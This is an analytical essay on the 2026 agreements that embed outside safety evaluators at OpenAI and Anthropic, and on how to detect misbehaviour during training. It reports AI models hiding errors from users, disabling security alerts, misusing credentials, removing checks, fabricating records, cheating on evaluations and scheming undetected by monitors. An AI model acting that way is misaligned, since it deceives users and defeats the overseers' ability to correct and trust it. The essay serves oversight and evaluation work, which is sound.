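On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each one begins with a question that OpenAI and the evaluator have agreed on in advance. The evaluator's access depends on "what each evaluation needs", according to the announcement as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

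Apollo Research studies whether AI models secretly work against the people who build them. It will place a team of six within OpenAI for four months, although The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, a Russian news report, notes that the start date is still unknown. The team will assess four claims about "subversion", meaning covert action against the developers' intentions:

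- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion if it occurred.

The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth. If a model can plan without leaving a trace that monitors recognise, a clean record in tests and internal use proves little. Together the four claims resemble the core of a safety case, and OpenAI describes its first assessments as complementing its own safety cases. But the terms do not require training to stop if Apollo rejects a claim.

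In the first stage, Apollo will receive selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of interventions during training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. It will see only part of the source code, and OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

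METR's agreement with OpenAI covers much less than its agreement with Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run. Within these limits, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. The two have provisionally agreed to a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not yet settled its scope. It would follow a three-week exercise on the same subject, which METR published on 22 October.

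Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for models in post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training. In the invented case, Transluce would assess whether the 200 programming tasks were likely to bring out an escape attempt. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how test results influence release decisions. This second assessment would bring an outside group closer to OpenAI's release gate than any of the first assessments do.

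Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the insides of OpenAI's models to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire could be well placed to spot a problem early in a run, but it would tell the people in charge of that run first.

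### Attesting to what employees say

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at the invented company tells the evaluator over lunch that somebody raised the limit on escape attempts from 1% to 5% the day after the test. She isn't allowed to publish this on the engineer's word, so she looks for an older copy of the test plan. If she finds one, she has established the change independently and can report it. Otherwise she has to ask the company to attest to it. If the company refuses, she can write that it declined to confirm something relevant, so she cannot vouch for the limit. Careful readers will be suspicious, but they won't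 learn that the company raised the limit.

The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an engineer can misremember a number or repeat a rumour, and a false accusation in a published report would be hard to undo. But a request for attestation also reveals to the company what the evaluator has heard, and if only a dozen people may talk to her, managers might guess who told her.

OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

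Employees also have a recent reason to be careful. In October OpenAI fired three of them for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, an employee who is unsure which account to believe may say nothing, which would leave nothing to attest to.

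### The terms compared

No published account of these agreements mentions a power for evaluators to stop work. Reuters' report on Anthropic's announcement does not describe one, and neither do the passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI were eager to show how much they had conceded, so they would very likely have mentioned a power to halt training if they had granted one.

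| Evaluator | Scope | Duration | Access | Publication right | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No approval needed; limited redactions, which METR may dispute | None mentioned |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | One review | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval | None mentioned |
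| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records; pre-approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; attestation rule | None mentioned |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | No length reported | Checkpoints, task records and monitoring records from that run | No separate terms reported; OpenAI's usual practice is to redact confidential information | None mentioned |
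| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | Selected models, tests, results and documents; pre-approved staff | Nothing about internal-only models | None mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, including during training | No length reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings; main audience is OpenAI's researchers | None mentioned |

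### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

Altman promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements and approves of the four organisations, but he thinks their access is "nothing like employee level". The assessments are short pilots, and the assessors can talk only to certain people and cannot read employees' Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention researchers "who can provide context" for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire.

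Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This omission matters most for a gate, because although Apollo might discover that a model learned to deceive and METR might find misbehaviour that the monitors missed, neither is asked to check whether the chief executive overruled a recommendation to stop. At Anthropic, METR's remit does include the company's practices.

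The three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge and say that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, outside assessors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The three are in a dispute with OpenAI, so their view of its motives deserves some caution, but anyone can check their complaint about access by comparing the published terms with the pledge.

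METR had already proposed in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo's partial view of the source code and METR's samples from one run fall short of this proposal.

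Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, says the pilots give evaluators deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing safety claims. A spokesperson defended the pilots by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary statement that AI executives signed in September, but did not mention Altman's earlier pledge.

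The lack of a standard is a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced a broader arrangement a month earlier with METR, one of the organisations that OpenAI then engaged. OpenAI had also moved away from the pledge well before November. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessment call for clearly defined requests, agreed in advance, and for proportionate access within legal, security and intellectual property limits. The pilots follow those principles closely, whereas an employee can come across a problem that nobody asked her to look for.

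On the terms announced so far, the critics are right that OpenAI has not kept its pledge, though it did grant more access than a tester gets who receives only a finished model. OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still keep the pledge later, but the only later step with an approximate date is Transluce's second assessment, which is still only an intention.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced embedded evaluators. All three signed the White House Accord (xAI under the name SpaceXAI), which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. A company could meet that pledge by hiring a firm to test finished models.

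Google and Meta have given outsiders access for limited periods. Both took part, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, for an assessment that covered one month. In May, Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark for sabotage and evaluation awareness, among other things, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. xAI did not take part in METR's pilot, but METR's *Featured Research* lists it among the companies that have provided access to models for its work.

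Google DeepMind has also tried a method that protects the evaluator's secrets. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes a post in which three DeepMind researchers write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. An embedded evaluator who works on the company's laptop may reveal her test questions, and a developer who knows them could train a model to pass. The method addresses this weakness, but it doesn't show the evaluator what happened during training or who decided to continue.

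### Publication as a sanction

An evaluator who cannot stop a run can still make it harder for the company to ignore its own gate. A chief executive who overrides a hold has to persuade only a few people, who may share his interest in an early release, if no one outside the board will learn of it. If the evaluator can publish the override, the chief executive also has to consider customers, investors and public officials. Both Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to avoid such a disclosure, and California's attorney general cited the Hugging Face attack when he sued OpenAI in November.

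Whether this deters the chief executive depends on how likely he thinks disclosure is. Let *G* be what the company gains by ignoring the hold and *L* what it loses if the public finds out. Let *d* be the chance that the evaluator discovers the override, and *s* the chance that, once she has, a clear account reaches the public in time to matter. If the chief executive weighs only these costs, he will respect the hold when

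*d* × *s* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose that finishing three weeks earlier is worth $20 million and that exposure would cost $100 million. If *d* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.9, the expected loss is $72 million, and he has good reason to wait. If redactions and delays reduce *s* to 0.2, the expected loss falls to $16 million, and he gains by continuing. Access alone does not deter him, since the evaluator sees just as much in both cases.

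Redaction reduces *s* when it removes the details readers need to understand a finding. "The model tried to leave its network in 4.5% of tasks, and the chief executive lifted the hold" is a serious accusation. "The model showed some unwanted behaviour, which the company addressed" could describe the same events, but nobody would cancel a contract over it. The right to dispute a redaction helps because the evaluator can warn readers that something is missing, and it works best if the evaluator can also describe the kind of evidence the company removed. Transluce's restriction is harder to overcome. A model in training is internal-only, so Transluce could not publish a finding about it while a hold would still make a difference.

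A report can appear too late to affect a training run, even if nobody removes anything from it. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven and nine weeks later. METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face appeared on 26 August. The researchers had expected to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. A reinforcement learning run could easily finish in the weeks before such a report appears, though the report may still make the company more careful with its next run.

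An evaluator could shorten the delay by first publishing a brief notice stating only that the company overrode a hold and when. The notice would not need to include customer data, legal advice or details of a model's architecture, so on the reported terms METR could probably publish one about Anthropic without waiting for a full assessment. An evaluator at OpenAI would be in a weaker position because none of the four assessments covers the company's compliance with its own rules, and the attestation rule would apply if someone at Apollo heard about the override from an employee.

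Evaluators may also soften their own reports to protect their access. METR and Redwood Research said they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced what they wrote and redacted. Readers can question a visible redaction, but they can't tell when an evaluator has softened a sentence. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their access "comes at a cost". More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings and for protection from retaliation, which matters here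 because evaluators depend on the developer for access.

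## Who pays for, chooses and staffs the evaluators

Besides controlling evaluators' access, a developer may choose them, pay them, buy other services from their employer or hire their staff.

Suppose an outside evaluator at the invented company has to judge the disputed transcript, in which the model sent one message to an outside address. The trigger applies only if she calls the message an escape attempt.

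The company may have determined the evaluator's finding before she arrived, by choosing a firm that counts only sustained attempts to escape. She then applies the firm's method honestly and excuses the message. If the company pays the firm, her director may remember that the contract is up for renewal in January and suggest that she use the word "ambiguous". If the company can end her access, she may save her objections for something worse. Her firm may also earn money by installing the company's models in banks, and a colleague from that department may ask whether the report could wait until after the launch. If the company hires her best engineer halfway through the analysis, her finding may arrive three weeks late, after the run has ended.

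Nobody in these examples has to lie, because a disputed transcript leaves room for a gentler reading.

A developer can also pressure an evaluator without paying it. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test Astra before release, NPR reports. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

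### The evaluators' open letter

Evaluators and researchers set out their own terms on 18 September 2026 in a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and do not make any payment depend on their findings. Evaluators disclose and mitigate any remaining conflicts.
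2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access. They can speak promptly and without a filter to the developer's board, and redactions are limited in time and purpose.
4. Developers do not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that they can count on afterwards.
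5. Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluators. A yearly contract with a fixed fee would meet the first condition, but it would fail the fourth if the developer could decline to renew it after a bad report. For a gate, the most useful demand may be the direct line to the board, because an evaluator could raise a disputed finding there without going through the chief executive. The letter's demands do not include a power for evaluators to stop work.

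Several signatories run evaluation organisations and stand to gain from the rule against other business, which would keep large consulting firms out of their field. The rule is still sensible. These signatories have also accepted less than they asked for. Jacob Steinhardt, chief executive of Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce agreed not to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. This supports Kokotajlo's point about bargaining power.

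### Faculty, METR and Goodfire

Anthropic announced its evaluation partnership with Accenture, which owns Faculty, on the day the letter appeared. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That figure is planned investment, not Faculty's fee, but Anthropic pays for Faculty's work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the companies also run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluators addressed this potential conflict of interest.

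The joint business is probably a greater threat to Faculty's independence than the fee. Accenture has about 9,000 clients and annual revenue of about $70 billion, so losing an evaluation contract would do it little harm. But Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and an alarming report from Faculty could hurt those sales, which gives Accenture a reason for caution even if Anthropic never complains. If the joint group counts as "significant", the arrangement does not meet the letter's first condition.

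ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic's deal with Faculty is not exclusive. Anthropic later gave METR wider rights. In the long term, Anthropic wants funding for the evaluators to come from pooled or government sources.

METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and it said OpenAI did not pay it for its report on the Hugging Face attack. But METR has disclosed that working with unreleased models and having access to products without paying for all the computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. METR also assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that assessment, but METR approved the final text.

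Critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rule does not fully address this criticism because it covers AI companies and their executives, and an investor in Anthropic may be neither. However, METR has far less at stake commercially in Anthropic's success than Accenture does.

Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI considered buying the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The price would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers, according to a Chinese summary of the report (IT之家's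 *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*). Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025.

Goodfire avoided the clearest breach of the letter's conditions by turning down a sale. But it still has reason to please OpenAI, a valuable partner and possible future buyer. This incentive matters little while Goodfire helps OpenAI's engineers find faults, because the engineers want to hear about them. It would matter much more if OpenAI cited Goodfire's work as independent evidence that a training run was safe to continue.

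### How much six people can read

According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the growth if donors will pay the commitments over several years. Even so, METR's funding has grown faster than its capacity to inspect. It has fewer than 50 full-time employees, six of whom have access to Anthropic's systems, while the leading developers employ thousands.

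For the Hugging Face investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Lab. To read every transcript themselves, each researcher would have needed to read 72 a day, which allows less than seven minutes per transcript in an eight-hour day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports.

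California counts 80 incidents that showed a loss of control in its lawsuit against OpenAI, according to ITPro. At 18 researcher-days each, investigating them all would take 1,440 researcher-days, or about a year for a team of six. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI has only four months. Many of the incidents were probably simpler than the Hugging Face attack, but the estimate excludes any work done away from OpenAI's offices.

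A small team can still learn a lot from a sample. Suppose the invented company's training run produces a million records of attempted tasks, and six evaluators each read 50 a day for 60 working days. They read 18,000 records, or 1.8%. If the model misbehaves in one attempt in 5,000, the chance that a random sample of this size contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 ≈ 97%.

Sampling is much less effective for finding decisions. If the chief executive's override of a hold appears in a single memo, and the evaluators read a random 1.8% of the company's memos, they have a 1.8% chance of finding it. In practice they would search for likely words, but they have to know what to look for. The company could solve much of this problem by routinely sending them every trigger result, hold and override. They could then use sampling to check whether the company had left anything out.

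Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs proposes judging Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable, Global Security Mag reports. That is a good test of the company's commitment, but even a much larger team would read only a fraction of the records and would still need employees to point out the important ones.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three employees. They were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The allegations against them included sharing confidential material with an outside safety organisation, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

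Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports. He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

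Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three researchers wrote in a joint letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. They addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, and published it on 8 October.

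OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It declined to discuss individual cases, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports.

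Without the evidence from the investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a clear rule. CNBC quotes Balesni as writing that former colleagues worry about searches of their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

Because of such worries, an evaluator might never get the tip that would lead her to the one memo about an override. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing a list of what employees may tell embedded evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within it. The open letter asks developers to let staff speak candidly, but it would help employees less because its protection from retaliation covers only the evaluators.

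### Ways to make evaluators more independent

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluators. No single developer can cut off an evaluator's income after a bad report. But if each developer still chooses its own evaluator, the invented company can keep picking the firm whose method leads it to excuse the disputed message.

Having a third party assign evaluators deals with that problem, because an evaluation firm could not then win work by being lenient. Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Lab. Third-party assignment would probably strengthen a safety gate more than pooled funding alone, because the choice of evaluator can affect a finding even when everyone is honest. It is also easy to combine with pooled funding.

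Brundage is most confident that evaluators should have an explicit funding policy, so that they do not drift into taking AI companies' money and applying weak standards. He cites financial auditing as a cautionary example. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so it still has some of the dependence on developers that METR has disclosed.

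Rotation would replace an evaluator after a fixed term. She would not be seeking renewal, and her successor might question findings that she had learned to excuse. But the successor would have to learn the company's systems from scratch, which could take months. There are also few organisations to rotate among, since METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Rotating individuals within one organisation would preserve more knowledge, but the organisation would still have an interest in keeping its access.

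A cooling-off period would bar evaluators from joining a developer for perhaps a year after inspecting it. This would make a job offer less tempting during an inspection, though some good candidates might refuse to work under the rule. A similar wait for people moving from a developer to an evaluator would partly address Sacks' complaint about staff ties, but it would also temporarily exclude the people who know best where a developer's records are.

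Under accreditation, an outside body would check an evaluator's competence and conflicts of interest before she starts. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that governments license such organisations, and some US states have begun to act on the idea. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

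An accrediting body would also need a way to grade inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework with 48 authors that AVERI published in January 2026, defines four AI Assurance Levels. According to MINT Lab, it argues that a credible audit depends on deep and secure access to non-public information. Public grades could stop a developer from presenting an evaluator's four days with a finished model as equivalent to months inside the company.

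As long as embedded evaluation is voluntary, a developer can still refuse to admit an evaluator chosen by an outside body, or make her leave. Kokotajlo told NPR that changing the balance of power would require laws that mandate outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

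## What can be found while a model is still training

Even an evaluator whom the developer neither pays nor chooses can report only what she finds in the evidence from a training run. She can test checkpoints, read the records of what the model did in training and how the training software scored it, and observe how early versions behave when employees use them for work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to gather such evidence: fixed tests, observation of models at work, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

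### OpenAI's three approaches

When OpenAI's staff learn that models can fail in a certain way, they often write a fixed test for it and run it on each new model. Recent tests check, among other things, whether an agent gets around an explicit refusal, conceals from a user why it could not finish a task, or carries out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, staff can compare one model with the next, but the tests cover only failures that somebody thought to include.

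Observation can reveal failures that nobody anticipated. During reinforcement learning, monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, and OpenAI tracks these flags across training steps to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The company also monitors internal use, where models work with real tools and infrastructure. In one case, an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. A test author would probably not have thought of that misunderstanding. But monitors miss things, OpenAI's researchers use models differently from customers, and when a safeguard blocks an action, staff can't see what the model would have done next.

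OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to risk. These AI systems have a lot of computing power to change a task, observe how the model responds and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

An audit can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little idea of how often the failure would occur, because the auditor searches for the circumstances that produce it. A model that fails only on the 4,000th contrived attempt may be more dangerous than one that fails sooner, if the circumstances that make it fail are common in real work. OpenAI therefore turns confirmed audit findings into fixed tests that it can use to compare models.

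### What the finished model no longer shows

Testers of a finished model can run fixed tests and audits, but they lack the model's training history. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that they may therefore miss scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to act and its developers cannot follow its reasoning well enough to predict its behavior in other situations. An earlier checkpoint may be worse at choosing when to act, or its reasoning may be easier to follow.

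Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. It has not yet seen a schemer of this kind emerge, so nobody can say which tests would catch one. There is better evidence that checkpoints differ in less extreme ways. Apollo compared an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 with the version that Anthropic released in 2025. The released model schemed half as often as the early one when the test gave it no particular goal, but its rate did not change significantly when the instructions pushed it strongly towards one. Apollo had advised against deploying the early version and remained unsure whether that advice was right or overcautious.

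Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that joint work with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what seems likely to score well with the grader, the software that scores their attempts, over what the user asked for. OpenAI has also published that, partway through training, GPT-5.6 Sol started to write notes telling its successors to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

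Apollo proposes three levels of outside access to a training run. Evaluators can test checkpoints, inspect the training data and the model's scored attempts, or review the engineers' decisions during the run. At each level, the evaluator at the invented company would learn something different about the tasks on which the model could get full marks by fetching an answer from elsewhere. Suppose the model's written reasoning at week three included the sentence "the grader will accept this if I copy it", but such sentences had disappeared by week five.

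She would learn from the checkpoints that the sentences had appeared and then disappeared, and from the scored attempts whether the model had earned full marks while writing them. If it had, training had been reinforcing the behaviour, which is more worrying than the same sentences in a test that never affected the model. She would learn from the engineers' records why the sentences disappeared. The engineers might have repaired the grader, or they might have added examples of more honest-looking reasoning, in which case the model could still be copying answers without writing about it.

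Apollo worries about the second kind of repair even when each instance is reasonable. If engineers respond to enough bad signs in this way, they end up selecting for a model that shows no bad signs. Someone testing the finished model could not tell which kind of repair the engineers had made.

Developers hesitate to share this material because it includes some of their most valuable secrets. One of Apollo's suggestions is to find two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and share only the training data used between them. The evaluator gets the data most likely to explain the change, and the developer reveals only a small part of the run. The method depends on regular checkpoint tests, because somebody has to notice the change first.

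### Ruling out rare failures

A clean checkpoint test is weak evidence about rare behaviour. The upper bound on the true rate *p* after *n* clean, independent trials again comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5%. For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Under the statistical rule of three, a team needs about 30,000 clean trials to rule out a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A rate that low can still matter, because an agent system that attempts a million tasks a week would misbehave about 100 times each week.

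Few teams have 30,000 different tasks. The engineers at the invented company might run their 200 tasks 150 times each, but those attempts are not independent, since a task that does not tempt the model on the first attempt probably won't on the next. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per task and *ρ* measures how alike the results of repeated attempts are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if *ρ* is only 0.05, the divisor is 8.45, and the 30,000 attempts count as about 3,550 independent ones. The team has then ruled out a rate of roughly 1 in 1,200, although readers of its report may think it has ruled out 1 in 10,000.

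A training run produces far more attempts than any test, and monitoring software can read all of them, but it is hard to separate real cases from the monitor's mistakes. Suppose the run produces a million records and the model misbehaves in 200 of them, or one in every 5,000. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless records will produce 180 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so only 15% of its flags will be correct. Six evaluators who each read 50 records a day could sort the flags in four days, which is fast for an investigation but slow for an experiment that is still running.

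If the monitor raises no flags, the rule of three applies only to behaviour that the monitor can recognise. A million records without a flag do not rule out a kind of deception that the monitor always misses.

### False alarms

Testing often has a cost of its own. Suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints during a run, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm about a harmless model. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

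1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

In practice, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and the tests reuse tasks, so the chance of at least one false alarm is below 64%. But one faulty task can also set off the alarm at several checkpoints in a row, and these repeated alarms look like confirmation even though they come from the same mistake.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each test. If each test has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over the whole run falls to about 5%. For the invented company's 200 tasks, this stricter standard raises the number of escape attempts needed to show a true rate above 1% from six to eight. But it makes the test much worse at finding real problems. A model with a true rate of 3% has a 56% chance of making at least six attempts and only a 25% chance of at least eight.

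Retesting works better. The company can keep six as the first alarm and then test the same checkpoint on 1,000 new tasks, where 16 attempts would confirm the problem. A model whose true rate is 1% has at most a 5% chance of failing each test, so it will fail both at most 0.25% of the time. A model with a true rate of 3% will fail the larger test more than 99% of the time. The company therefore gets the same protection from false alarms and loses almost none of its ability to catch the bad model. It still has to decide whether training continues during the retest, which is a question about the burden of proof.

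A developer can also test less often but time the tests better. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested testing when a model in training surpasses the previous best on general benchmarks. This timing suits tests of dangerous ability, which tends to grow with general ability. It is less suitable for tests of behaviour, because one badly designed group of training tasks can teach a model to cheat without improving its benchmark scores.

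### Two tests without a usable answer

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The attempt failed because the model cheated so often. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended on how it scored those attempts:

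| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Its standard method is to mark cheating as failure, and there is a good argument for this, since a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work. But the cheating also hides whether the model could have done the work honestly. If a developer had set a trigger at 40 hours, the run would continue under the first scoring rule and stop under the other two. Whether it stopped would therefore depend on a rule chosen by people who already knew the results.

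METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was reasonable, but it relied partly on the developer's own figures, which METR's test was supposed to supplement.

Anthropic gave Apollo Research a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 to test for alignment risks before the model's release in February 2026. Apollo looked at the model but declined to provide any formal assessment of its safety. It lists the refusal among its results in *A Science of Scheming* but gives no reason.

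A gate needs a rule for unusable test results. If a run continues unless a test shows danger, an unusable result has the same effect as a clean one. The developer would then have no reason to help the evaluator get a better answer, and a model that cheats on every test could pass more easily than one that attempts the tests honestly.

### Models that recognise a test

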